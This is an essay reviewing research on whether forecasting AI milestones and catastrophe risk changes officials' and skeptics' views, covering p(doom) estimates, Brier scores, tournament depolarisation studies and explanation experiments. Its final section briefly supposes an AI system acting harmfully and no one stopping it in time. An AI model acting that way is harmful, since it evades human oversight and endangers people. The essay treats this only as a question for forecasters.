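# Does forecasting AI milestones change how officials and skeptics judge AI risk?

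## What would forecasting have to change, and how could it do so?

Forecasting an AI milestone means estimating the probability that a precise event will happen before a stated date, such as an AI system passing a named test or causing a stated amount of damage. Some researchers propose that government officials, AI researchers and skeptics should all make such forecasts, and expect that doing so would improve how they judge the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. Officials here are people who make or carry out public policy, not think-tank researchers who advise on it. Skeptics are people who give AI catastrophe a very low probability, even if they expect machines to outdo scientists within a few years. The proposal grew out of research on political forecasting that began in the 1980s, and much of the evidence behind it concerns wars, leaders and oil prices rather than AI.

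### How far apart the estimates are

In September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun, by contrast, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that remark alongside Hinton's admission that all such numbers are wild guesses.

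In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and competitions, asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2050. The median forecast was 2%, a figure the institute repeated in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

Amodei's 25% and the panel's 2% are estimates of different outcomes. The panel's figure is for AI directly killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, by 2050. Amodei gave no death threshold or deadline. He said he hated the term "p(doom)" and answered in his own words. The institute described his 25% as a forecast of human extinction within the next few decades, which goes beyond his quoted words.

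People use "doom" to mean different things. Some mean literal extinction, as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A lower threshold can produce much higher estimates. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, but that could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The expert panel's definition, by contrast, requires several hundred times as many deaths. Some of the spread in published estimates therefore comes from differing definitions, and an exercise that only made people define their terms would narrow it.

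### Questions that someone can score

A forecasting question is about the future and has a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. It resolves when the answer becomes known and someone records it. Two kinds of question matter most for AI.

A milestone question is about what AI will be able to do by a given date. For *Wave 2* (2025), experts on the same panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. In August and September 2025, they gave probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

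Small differences in wording can decide the answer to such a question. A stricter version on Metaculus (2024), a public forecasting website, requires that the AI system operate independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. A question about the award of the prize would be stricter in another way, because CMI requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. If a mathematician and an AI system found a proof together in 2026, it could satisfy the panel's wording but not the Metaculus wording, and it could not win the prize before 2028.

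The panelists interpreted the question differently. LEAP found that those who gave high probabilities tended to read "substantially assist" broadly, while those who gave low ones tended to read it narrowly. Many low forecasters also pointed to the two-year wait, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible however good the mathematics was. Two people with the same beliefs about AI could therefore give quite different numbers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, excluded another question, about AI in school classrooms, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

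An incident question is about harm, such as whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert gave this 62% and members of the public gave it 35%. The difficult part of the rules for such a question is defining causation. Under the rules of a similar question on a public forecasting site, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, the harm must come from a single event that would not have happened without the AI, and an ordinary software bug does not count. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths alone would meet the $1 billion threshold.

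Strict rules can exclude relevant events, as the panel soon found. Its members had forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This arguably bore out forecasters who had expected governments to step in, but the Forecasting Research Institute explained that it did not count under the rules because the models had already been released.

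### How the scoring works

For questions with a yes-or-no answer, the panel's organisers use the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and a forecast of 40% scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. If the event does not happen, the same two forecasts score 0.01 and 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

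When scores are based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome, people can expect the best score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone privately believes 40% but announces 10%, perhaps to seem hard to fool. Given their beliefs, they should expect a score of 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33. Announcing 40% would give an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, which is better because lower scores are more accurate. Murphy and colleagues warn that this incentive can fail if organisers give large prizes only to the top performers, since people may then have reason to exaggerate their forecasts for a small chance at first place.

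A single score is weak evidence of anyone's skill, but scores over hundreds of questions do distinguish better forecasters from worse ones. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on world events. Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored in the early 2010s; the rest earned the label on a public forecasting site. Their advantage persisted from year to year. Mellers and colleagues, in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015), concluded that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that forecasting changes how people think. Their record on AI is weaker. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped.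 Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that they and the general public underestimated recent progress the most.

### Tetlock's case for tournaments

The main advocate of scoring people in this way is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. In the 1980s he noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and he began collecting predictions he could check later (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). His 2005 book drew on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, who did little better than chance.

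His argument starts from the way people talk about policy. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that someone who warns that a policy "might" lead to disaster could mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. If the disaster does not come, the speaker can reply that it almost happened or that it will happen eventually, so no result ever counts against them. People arguing about AI can easily give both replies, and Murphy and colleagues, including Tetlock, complain that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts".

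A tournament removes that cover because everyone forecasts the same questions and the organisers publish, or at least compare, the scores. People whose side does badly must admit the mistake or play it down, and playing it down gets harder with each round. Tetlock and colleagues also wanted rival camps to agree in advance to adjust their confidence according to the results. They expected participants to make more cautious claims, and the two sides' probabilities to move closer together once the evidence clearly favoured one side.

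That expectation was a conjecture in 2014. The IARPA tournament had shown that training, teamwork and better averaging make forecasts more accurate. The winning team's best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86% of daily forecasts. But the tournament had not shown that people in a polarised policy debate soften their positions. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock's frequent co-author, still spoke of this as a hope when she described tournaments as a way to "pry open closed minds" in *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets* (2017). A finding from Tetlock's 2005 study points the other way. The experts with the strongest need for settled answers were especially likely to resist admitting mistakes, though that study had no public winners or losers to put pressure on them.

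### Four routes to a changed view

A tournament does several things to a participant at once, and any of them might be what changes a view.

One way forecasting could change people's views is by making them put a belief into numbers. A skeptic who calls AI catastrophe "science fiction" has to decide whether that means one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and may find that they have no reason to prefer either. This can happen within minutes, while the person is working alone and before any forecasting question has resolved.

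Forecasting can also expose people to the reasons of those who disagree with them. Forecasters on a team argue with each other, and panels often collect written explanations along with the forecasts. But people can hear opposing reasons in an ordinary debate too, so if someone changes their mind after a forecasting workshop, the forecasting itself may have had no effect.

Of the ways forecasting could change a participant's judgment, Tetlock's argument relies most on seeing a question resolve, because participants do not choose the result. This is slow and works only for questions with near deadlines. An official in office now gets no such feedback from a question about catastrophe by 2050. Much of the appeal of milestone and incident questions is that some resolve within a year or two.

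Finally, a person can read other people's forecasts, and an official needs only a briefing note for this. AI models can also supply the forecasts. Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has published risk forecasts from a group of leading models, whose median probability for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6% at launch. Harford doubts that reading forecasts can replace making them. He compares it to having a language model write one's essay, where the text may be excellent but the person who typed the prompt has not done the thinking.

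If reading forecasts is enough, a government can circulate a table of probabilities with almost no effort. If the benefit comes from making one's own forecasts and seeing them turn out wrong, the table will do little, and officials would have to spend hours forecasting over many months.

### Five things that might change

Whether "views of AI risk" have changed also depends on which view a researcher measures.

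| What might change | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|
| Expected AI progress | The probability a person gives on milestone questions, before and after |
| Estimated risk | The probability a person gives to a defined catastrophe or incident |
| Certainty | The width of the range a person puts around their best guess |
| The gap between groups | The distance between the median forecasts of skeptics and of people who are worried |
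| Support for a policy | Answers about a specific measure, such as mandatory safety tests |

A skeptic may come to expect much faster progress and keep the same estimate of risk, because they never thought slow progress was what kept people safe. Research on the economy suggests that this could be common. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable systems would do, and less because they have different beliefs about how soon such systems will arrive. If the same is true of disagreement about catastrophe, which the study did not test, resolving a milestone question would leave most of that disagreement in place.

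Certainty is separate from both the estimate itself and the gap between groups. A person can stay at 2% while widening the range they consider reasonable from "1% to 3%" to "0.1% to 15%", and an official who did so might well become more interested in precautions. Across the panel's early questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation to individuals' doubt about their own answers and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. Convergence is a narrowing of the gap between two groups, whether one side moved or both did.

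Forecasts affect policy views even less directly. Changing an official's forecast is at most a step towards changing which policies the official supports, because people who agree on the odds may still disagree about costs, or about whether governments can be trusted with the remedy.

### When a view does not move

Critics worry that such exercises entrench people, making them more extreme, more certain or less open to evidence than before. A skeptic whose estimate of the risk falls from 1% to 0.01% after an afternoon of argument has become more extreme. A skeptic who stays at 1% but no longer accepts that any result could change their mind has also become entrenched.

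An unchanged forecast does not show that a forecaster ignored new evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when the panel's organisers repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised theirs by more than that and 11% lowered theirs by more than that. Some of the 74% may have expected roughly what then happened, and so had little to revise.

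A skeptic whose estimate does not change may also be right. Counting an exercise as a success because skeptics raised their estimates assumes that those estimates were too low, and it will take a long time to find out whether they were. If two people give the same catastrophe a 2% and a 25% chance of happening by 2050, and it doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.0625. The skeptic scores better, but the skeptic gave that outcome a 98% chance and the other person gave it 75%, so it favours the skeptic by a factor of only about 1.3. Shorter-term questions offer a fairer test, provided that participants say beforehand which answers would change their estimate of the risk, and by how much.

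## Do people who take part in forecasting tournaments become less extreme?

The best-known evidence that forecasting softens people's views comes from a study of a two-year tournament on US domestic events, published in 2019 by the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes. People who actively took part had less polarised policy preferences than people who did not forecast, according to a summary by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts and forecasting training. The study tested a conjecture that Tetlock and his colleagues had made in 2014, and the result supported it, though how strongly depends on who the forecasters were.

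### The tournament on American politics

The study targeted the habit of stating predictions as certainties. *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, a Marginal Revolution blog post that reprints the paper's abstract, gives the example of people who announce that Donald Trump will start a ruinous trade war, or that he will save American factory workers. The tournament made participants give probabilities instead. One question, quoted in Harford (2018), *Why good forecasters become better people*, was whether Trump would announce in his first 100 days that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement.

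The researchers asked forecasters and non-forecasters to report their own political attitudes across several areas of policy and to describe the attitudes of the opposing side. Forecasters gave more moderate answers on both. The second result may matter as much as the first, since people who think their opponents are extremists have little reason to listen to them. Harford and Good Judgment give the direction of these differences but not their size, so we cannot tell from their accounts whether forecasters moved far enough to matter in a real dispute.

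There is also some doubt about whether forecasting made people more moderate. Harford writes that the researchers recruited people for a tournament, then randomly assigned some to forecast and others to a control group. That design can test cause and effect, because everyone had been willing to forecast and chance decided who did. But Good Judgment describes the moderate group as those who "actively engaged" in forecasting. If the researchers left out people who were assigned to forecast and then lost interest, the two groups may no longer have been alike.

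Suppose 100 people start a tournament, half strong partisans and half moderates, and the control group has the same mix. Over two years, 30 partisans and 10 moderates drop out of the tournament. Two-thirds of the remaining forecasters are now moderates, compared with half of the control group, even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing everyone they assigned to forecast, including dropouts, with everyone in the control group. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence that people who stick with forecasting are more moderate, but weaker evidence that forecasting made them more moderate.

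### Why forecasting might moderate people

The proposed explanation has three steps. First, giving a probability requires some nuance, because even a partisan who answers 95% admits some chance that the other side is right. *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief* offers some support for this step. In two nationally representative samples, of 269 and 270 people, it found that people were humbler about the political and moral beliefs they held as probabilities than about those they held as simply true or false, even after accounting for how extreme the beliefs were. This is a correlation, however, and people may think in probabilities about the subjects they already feel unsure of.

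Second, public accountability for accuracy rewards flexibility. Tetlock and colleagues expected it to discourage self-justification and encourage self-criticism. They noted that forecasters in the IARPA tournament showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters, whose judgement people often hold up as a model.

Third, feedback shows forecasters when they were wrong. Someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that did not happen has to explain the error, and may consider the other side's reasons more carefully next time.

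None of these steps leads directly to a change in policy views. Mellers and her co-authors proposed that moderation spreads because participants think critically about their beliefs while they forecast. They grouped tournaments with other exercises that increase humility, such as considering other perspectives, explaining causes and effects in detail (which tends to show people that they understand less than they thought), and justifying oneself to an audience whose opinions are unknown. If one of those other exercises also moderates views, organisers could run it in an afternoon, without any scoring.

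Harford also suggests, from his experience of scenario planning, that when a subject is contentious, people may find it safer to discuss what could happen than to argue about the present.

### Accurate forecasters move often, in small steps

There is better evidence that tournaments reward flexibility than that they moderate political attitudes. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 people who forecast 199 events over two years, and found that those who updated more often tended to be more accurate. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used all four years of the same tournament to examine how large the updates should be. It analysed 515 people working alone on 481 questions about world politics, half of which closed within 81 days.

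The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at each change. Those who later became superforecasters, and then worked in teams, made about five and moved by 11 points. The study used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower scores are better and a constant 50% scores 0.5. It estimated that an average untrained forecaster would score 0.36. An otherwise similar person would score 0.33 with 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 with only 1.1. The size of the changes mattered about as much. The estimated score was 0.33 for people who moved by 10 points at a time and 0.39 for those who moved by 31.

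Participants who often re-entered the same forecast instead of changing it were slightly less accurate than those who rarely re-entered theirs, with a difference of about 0.02.

Much of the link between small updates and accuracy arose because some people's first forecasts were already close and needed less correction, so the link doesn't show that smaller updates make a forecaster more accurate. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every update made larger or smaller, accuracy hardly changed. The best result came from making updates 20% to 30% larger, which improved scores by only 0.3%. Frequent updaters, by contrast, began no more accurate than anyone else but became more accurate than the others as a question went on.

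A one-hour training course changed how people revised their forecasts about foreign affairs. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to the course, which covered base rates, combining sources and responding to new information. They wrote in Scientific American that the trained group made smaller and more frequent updates. The trained group was also about 8% to 10% more accurate over each season.

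But flexible forecasters can still make extreme forecasts. When an outcome is nearly certain, a forecast close to 0 or 1 earns the best expected Brier score. The winning team in the IARPA tournament used a formula to make its averaged forecasts more extreme, and Tetlock and colleagues credited better statistical methods of this kind with the largest single share of the team's advantage. A tournament teaches people to match their confidence to the evidence, so whether they become less extreme depends on how strongly the evidence points one way.

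### Three years of forecasting human welfare

A later project set out to study the effects on participants more thoroughly. Its funder, the John Templeton Foundation, lists among its aims to "depolarize heated debates on high-stakes issues". *Testing the Power of Forecasting Tournaments to Foster Judgmental Accuracy, Intellectual Humility* (2022), a project poster by Kevin Chen, presents the hypothesis that seeing other perspectives and receiving feedback would make people humbler, which would in turn make them more open-minded, more accurate and less polarised.

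About 520 members of the public forecast measures of climate, public health, the economy and war, such as the US poverty rate and the number of armed conflicts that involve no state. Futurescape's *The tournament* says they made forecasts for one, two and twenty years ahead in the spring of 2022, and did so again in 2023 and 2024. In the second and third years, organisers told them how they had ranked, for example in the top or bottom 5%. Experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in a parallel tournament. To form the expert group, 28 scholars nominated 68 people with optimistic, pessimistic and realistic outlooks, and the organisers chose 34 of them, according to Futurescape's *The journey*.

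The main finding of *Predicting progress*, the paper on the three-year results, is that intellectually humbler participants were consistently more accurate, particularly on more volatile subjects. These participants, who better recognised the limits of their own knowledge, also updated their forecasts more often and set more realistic ranges around them. Political ideology and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems) predicted accuracy much less well. In their written explanations, accurate forecasters focused on base rates and uncertainty, while inaccurate ones relied on general pessimism.

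These results show which people forecast well, but they do not show that forecasting made anyone humbler, which was the first step in the project's hypothesis. The paper's abstract also does not report any depolarisation, although that was one of the project's stated aims. Showing that forecasting reduced polarisation would have required a comparison group of similar people who answered the same attitude surveys but did not forecast, and Futurescape describes no such group.

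The parallel tournament has the same gap. *Does participation in forecasting tournaments promote intellectual humility* (Lau, 2022), another student poster, compared 24 superforecasters with 19 experts, because superforecasters' long experience of tournaments might have made them humbler. The superforecasters updated more, but with so few people the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.105), and the experts were, if anything, more willing to acknowledge that things might change. Lau concluded that testing whether tournaments make people humbler would require having some people forecast in a tournament and others forecast alone.

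### Teammates who agree and teammates who differ

The project included one randomised comparison. In the first year, the organisers showed each member of the public the forecasts and reasons of five supposed teammates, then let them revise their own. They randomly assigned some people to see teammates who largely agreed with each other and others to see teammates who gave a wide range of answers and reasons. Chen (2023) analysed the results for 518 people in an undergraduate thesis, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*.

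Chen invented the teammates, adapting their contributions from real answers by the experts in the parallel tournament and editing them to increase either the agreement or the variety. This kept the two conditions comparable, but participants could not question or argue with their teammates as they could in a real team.

Participants who saw a wider range of views changed 6.7% of their forecasts, while those whose teammates agreed changed 9.7%. Most of the gap came from forecasts of the US poverty rate. For climate and war, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The overall result is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated more than 4,300 opportunities to update as independent, although each person supplied up to nine of them. Chen suggests that people may have been conforming to the group. Five teammates who agree put more pressure on a forecaster than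 five who differ, and their agreement also looks like stronger evidence.

In both groups, people kept their forecasts unchanged more than 90% of the time. Just reading other people's forecasts and reasons, which is all an official gets from a briefing note, had little effect here.

The extra updating did not make the forecasts more accurate. For example, the average error in one-year forecasts of the poverty rate was 0.99 percentage points among people with like-minded teammates and 1.02 among the others, and the groups' errors did not differ significantly on climate or war. *Predicting progress* likewise found that seeing a diverse set of forecasts did not make people more accurate over the full three years.

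Seeing diverse views also did not make people warmer towards political groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who had seen diverse views rated conservatives at 40.4 on average, compared with 46.3 among those who had seen agreement. Their ratings of liberals and moderates were also lower, but not significantly. Chen measured warmth only after the tournament, so we cannot tell whether either set of participants had become warmer or colder. The averages also combine each political group's supporters with its opponents, so they do not measure polarisation, which is the distance between the two. The comparison gives no reason to think that seeing a wider range of opinions reduces hostility, but it cannot show the effect of forecasting itself, because all the participants made forecasts.

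### From party politics to AI risk

The finding about opponents may be more useful for AI than the other findings from party politics. A skeptic who supposes that everyone on the other side is certain of doom could learn from a table of forecasts that many of them think catastrophe is unlikely, though far too likely to ignore. The skeptic could learn this before any of the forecast questions resolve. The tournament on existential risk, which had people with opposed views forecast the same catastrophes, is a closer test of this than anything about trade or tariffs.

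Moderation is harder to define for AI risk than for American politics, which has a recognisable middle ground. There is no obvious moderate position between a 0.1% and a 25% chance of catastrophe. *Too humble for words* argues that efforts to make people humbler lower their confidence whether or not their beliefs were well founded, so some people lose knowledge along with their overconfidence.

The findings about small steps come from questions on which people typically moved their estimates by 10 or 20 percentage points. A skeptic who raised a 0.1% estimate by 11 points would have multiplied it by more than 100.

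Feedback is the other large difference. According to *Too humble for words*, people develop expertise where they learn quickly and clearly that their predictions were wrong, and where they can isolate causes well enough. Questions that close in 81 days meet the first condition, but a question about catastrophe by 2050 does not. A skeptic could therefore become excellent at forecasting AI benchmarks, updating often and admitting errors, without getting any feedback on whether powerful systems would be dangerous.

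The participants also had less at stake than officials and AI skeptics do. Atanasov and colleagues note that their tournament's focus on events outside the United States may have limited the influence of ideology. An AI researcher who has publicly dismissed AI risk, or an official who has defended a policy on it, has a reputation that depends on the answer, and may find it harder to change their view than a volunteer forecasting a foreign election.

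## Does explaining how something works make people less sure of their opinions?

Mellers and her co-authors grouped tournaments with other humbling exercises, such as explaining causes and effects in detail. People who try to explain something this way usually rate their own understanding lower afterward. The evidence that it also moderates their opinions comes mostly from one 2013 paper, and larger studies have failed to repeat that result.

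### Rating, explaining, rating again

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. After that they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism (for a cylinder lock, how to pick it), read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Yılmaz (2021) reports in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* that Rozenblit and Keil ran 12 studies and that ratings fell after people tried to explain.

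The illusion was strong for devices such as toilets and for natural processes such as earthquakes. People judged themselves more accurately on facts, film plots and recipes. Rozenblit and Keil thought this was because people can tell whether they know a fact, such as the capital of Brazil, more easily than whether an explanation is complete, and because they are rarely asked for a full explanation in daily life.

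A more recent experiment lowered people's ratings of their own understanding without asking them to explain anything. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) showed 329 students pictures of 41 devices. Half saw each device whole, and half saw it opened up or in pieces. The students who saw whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, and those who saw the parts rated theirs at 4.22. Zemla and Corral think that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works.

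Education may not protect people from the illusion. Yılmaz describes research by Fisher and Keil in which highly educated people overestimated their understanding most in the field they had formally studied. Yılmaz doubts that expertise was the cause, because graduates may feel obliged to claim that they know their own subject, and a degree does not make someone an expert. The finding may therefore not apply to AI researchers.

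### From zippers to tax policy

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, proposed that extreme political opinions rest on the same illusion. They expected that people who had to explain how a policy works would discover how little they knew and adopt a more moderate position.

In the first of three experiments, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies: sanctions on Iran, a higher retirement age, single-payer health care, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, a national flat tax and merit pay for teachers. Each person then explained two of them. Average rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Participants also gave their position on each policy, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and the researchers measured how far it was from the midpoint:

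extremity = |position − 4|

Extremity scores run from 0 for a neutral position to 3 for the strongest possible one. Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28, equivalent to about one person in eight moving one point towards the middle and the rest not moving. Someone who has just written a poor explanation may feel obliged to soften their answer, so the researchers had the other 111 people give their positions only afterwards. Their average was 1.19, also below the first group's starting average.

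Fernbach and colleagues concluded that explaining how something works makes people less certain of their opinions, and that this uncertainty then makes those opinions more moderate. Less certain participants did hold much milder positions. But people with mild opinions may be less certain of them anyway, and the researchers measured certainty only once, after the explanation.

The second experiment compared explaining a mechanism with giving reasons. A mechanistic explanation describes, step by step, how a policy would produce its effects. For example, a cap on emissions makes coal power more expensive, so utilities burn less coal. A reason only has to support the person's position, so "polluters should pay" is enough. Reasons can draw on values, general principles or hearsay, and people can list them without noticing gaps in their knowledge.

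Of 141 recruits, 112 passed an attention check. The 47 who explained mechanisms lowered their ratings of their own understanding more than the 65 who listed reasons. Opinions became less extreme among those who explained and stayed as extreme among those who gave reasons, although the difference between the groups was of borderline statistical significance.

The analysis of the third experiment covered 92 people: 45 explained how cap and trade or a flat tax would work, and 47 listed reasons for their position on it. Everyone then received a 20-cent bonus, which they could keep, turn down or donate to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people who started with the strongest positions, those who explained the mechanism were less likely to donate than those who listed reasons. Among people with the weakest positions, there was no significant difference. Fernbach and colleagues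 took this to mean that explaining reduces donations. However, everyone did one of the two writing tasks, so it is also possible that listing reasons made people with strong positions more likely to donate.

### Larger studies did not find moderation

In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. They registered their plans in advance. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions were no less extreme, and they favoured their own political side as much as before. People who justified their existing beliefs came to hold them more strongly.

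In *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2023) found the opposite in Hong Kong. They ran three replications and extensions with 5,139 citizens, using more controversial policies than the original study. People held more extreme positions when they explained their understanding of a policy. The participants had recently lived through a serious political conflict, and the exercise may work differently on people who have spent months defending a side.

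Yılmaz ran two more replications, with 241 and 250 people, comparing explaining a mechanism with giving reasons. Explaining did not lower people's rated understanding or how extreme their opinions were any more than giving reasons did. Hatori and Bhandary (2024), in *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times*, found no significant average fall in either measure among 500 Japanese adults. People whose rated understanding fell tended to become more moderate, but the study had no control group. The task also asked for the advantages and disadvantages of staying at home, which is closer to listing reasons than to explaining a mechanism.

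Sources disagree about how well the finding has replicated. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists only the studies by Crawford and Ruscio and by Walker and colleagues, and marks both as failures. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Too humble for words*, cites three other papers as successful replications. Even so, the original effect was small, and studies several times larger should have found it more easily.

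### Does explaining expose a particular gap?

The finding that explaining something makes people humbler about their knowledge has held up better, but the effect may not work as Rozenblit and Keil supposed. They thought that people who try to explain a zipper discover what they don't know about zippers. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate their understanding of six items, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the items people had not explained.

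Their second and third experiments, with 327 and 264 recruits, added a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The second covered only mechanical devices, while the third also included snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China.

| What participants did before rating the item again | Devices only | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Explained that item | 3.47 to 3.11 | 4.07 to 3.86 |
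| Explained a different item | 3.47 to 3.03 | 4.01 to 3.59 |
| Copied out a text | 3.56 to 3.37 | 4.10 to 3.95 |

With devices, about half of the fall in ratings appeared even among people who had only copied a text. Some of the apparent humility may therefore come from rating the same thing twice. The rest seems to be a general feeling of ignorance that people carry from one subject to another. A skeptic who failed to explain how a helicopter flies might feel less sure that they understood AI, without learning anything about the weak points in their view of it.

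Feeling ignorant can still affect how people respond to others' opinions. Meyers and colleagues found earlier that after failing to explain an economic issue, people revised their opinions more towards a consensus of professional economists than towards the same consensus among members of the public. The effect was just as strong when they had failed to explain something unrelated, such as how recycling works. This is more promising for anyone who wants officials to take expert forecasts seriously, but those participants saw a consensus. AI experts disagree widely about catastrophe, so someone who feels ignorant still has to choose whom to believe.

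Making people less sure that they understood policies did not make them more tolerant either. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (2018), in *I know that I know nothing*, tested whether explaining policies would reduce people's dislike of groups whose political attitudes differ from their own. Their first experiment, with 296 people, found no effect overall but a hint of one among political moderates. A second experiment, with 492 people, found no sign of that effect, even though explaining the policies lowered people's ratings of their own understanding.

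In Voelkel and colleagues' second experiment, 41% of the people assigned to explain mechanisms did not finish, compared with 25% of those assigned to give reasons. Explaining is hard and sometimes embarrassing, and if the most overconfident people are the most likely to give up, dropout could distort the comparison, as it could in the tournament on American politics.

### Opinions that do not rest on a mechanism

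One explanation for the failed replications is that many political opinions never depended on a belief about how the policy works. Levy describes a 2022 study by Sloman and Vives (Sloman also co-authored the 2013 paper) that tested this with four policies. Explaining how the policies work lowered people's ratings of their own understanding of all four, but it made their opinions less extreme only on cancelling student debt and capping the price of medicines. Opinions did not become less extreme on background checks for gun buyers or stricter conditions for citizenship, which Sloman and Vives had classed as matters of values that people refuse to trade away.

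They suggest that policies move into that second group as parties adopt them, so explanation might no longer have moderated opinions in 2021 that it could moderate in 2013. This fits the results, but they proposed it after the replications had failed, and testing it would require following a single policy over time to see whether it changes in this way. Sloman has since put more weight on values. *The Cost of Conviction*, the abstract of a talk, reports that people are less willing to compromise when they frame an issue in terms of sacred values than when they think about consequences.

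AI risk could be either kind of issue. A probability of catastrophe is a claim about consequences, which a person can revise without giving up a principle. But for researchers with a public reputation at stake, the number may also show which side of the debate they are on.

Levy's worry that humbling exercises weaken well-founded beliefs applies here too. Very few people could explain how a vaccine works in enough detail to justify their support for vaccination, but they don't need to, because they have good grounds for trusting people who can. Similarly, if an official's estimate of AI risk comes from a panel of experts, the official's inability to explain how a catastrophe would happen is little evidence about whether the panel is right. Being unable to explain this matters much more for an AI researcher who has rejected the panel's estimate based on their own reasoning.

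Officials may also find it hard to tell which position they are in. Yılmaz describes experiments by Sloman and Rabb in which people rated their own understanding of a natural phenomenon higher if they heard that scientists understood it. The effect disappeared if people did not have access to the scientists' explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that such illusions of understanding will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get.

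### A mass-casualty event, step by step

There appears to be no published experiment that asks people to explain an AI risk or policy and then measures their opinions again. The rest of this section is therefore an inference from research on other subjects.

Suppose an organiser asks two people to explain how an AI system could, or could not, cause an event that kills a million people by 2050. One gives it a 25% chance and the other 1%. The worried person has to explain how the system would come to act harmfully or help someone who wanted to do harm, how that would kill so many people, and why nobody would stop it in time. The skeptic has to explain what would stop it and why that would still work against much more capable systems. Either may find a step they cannot explain.

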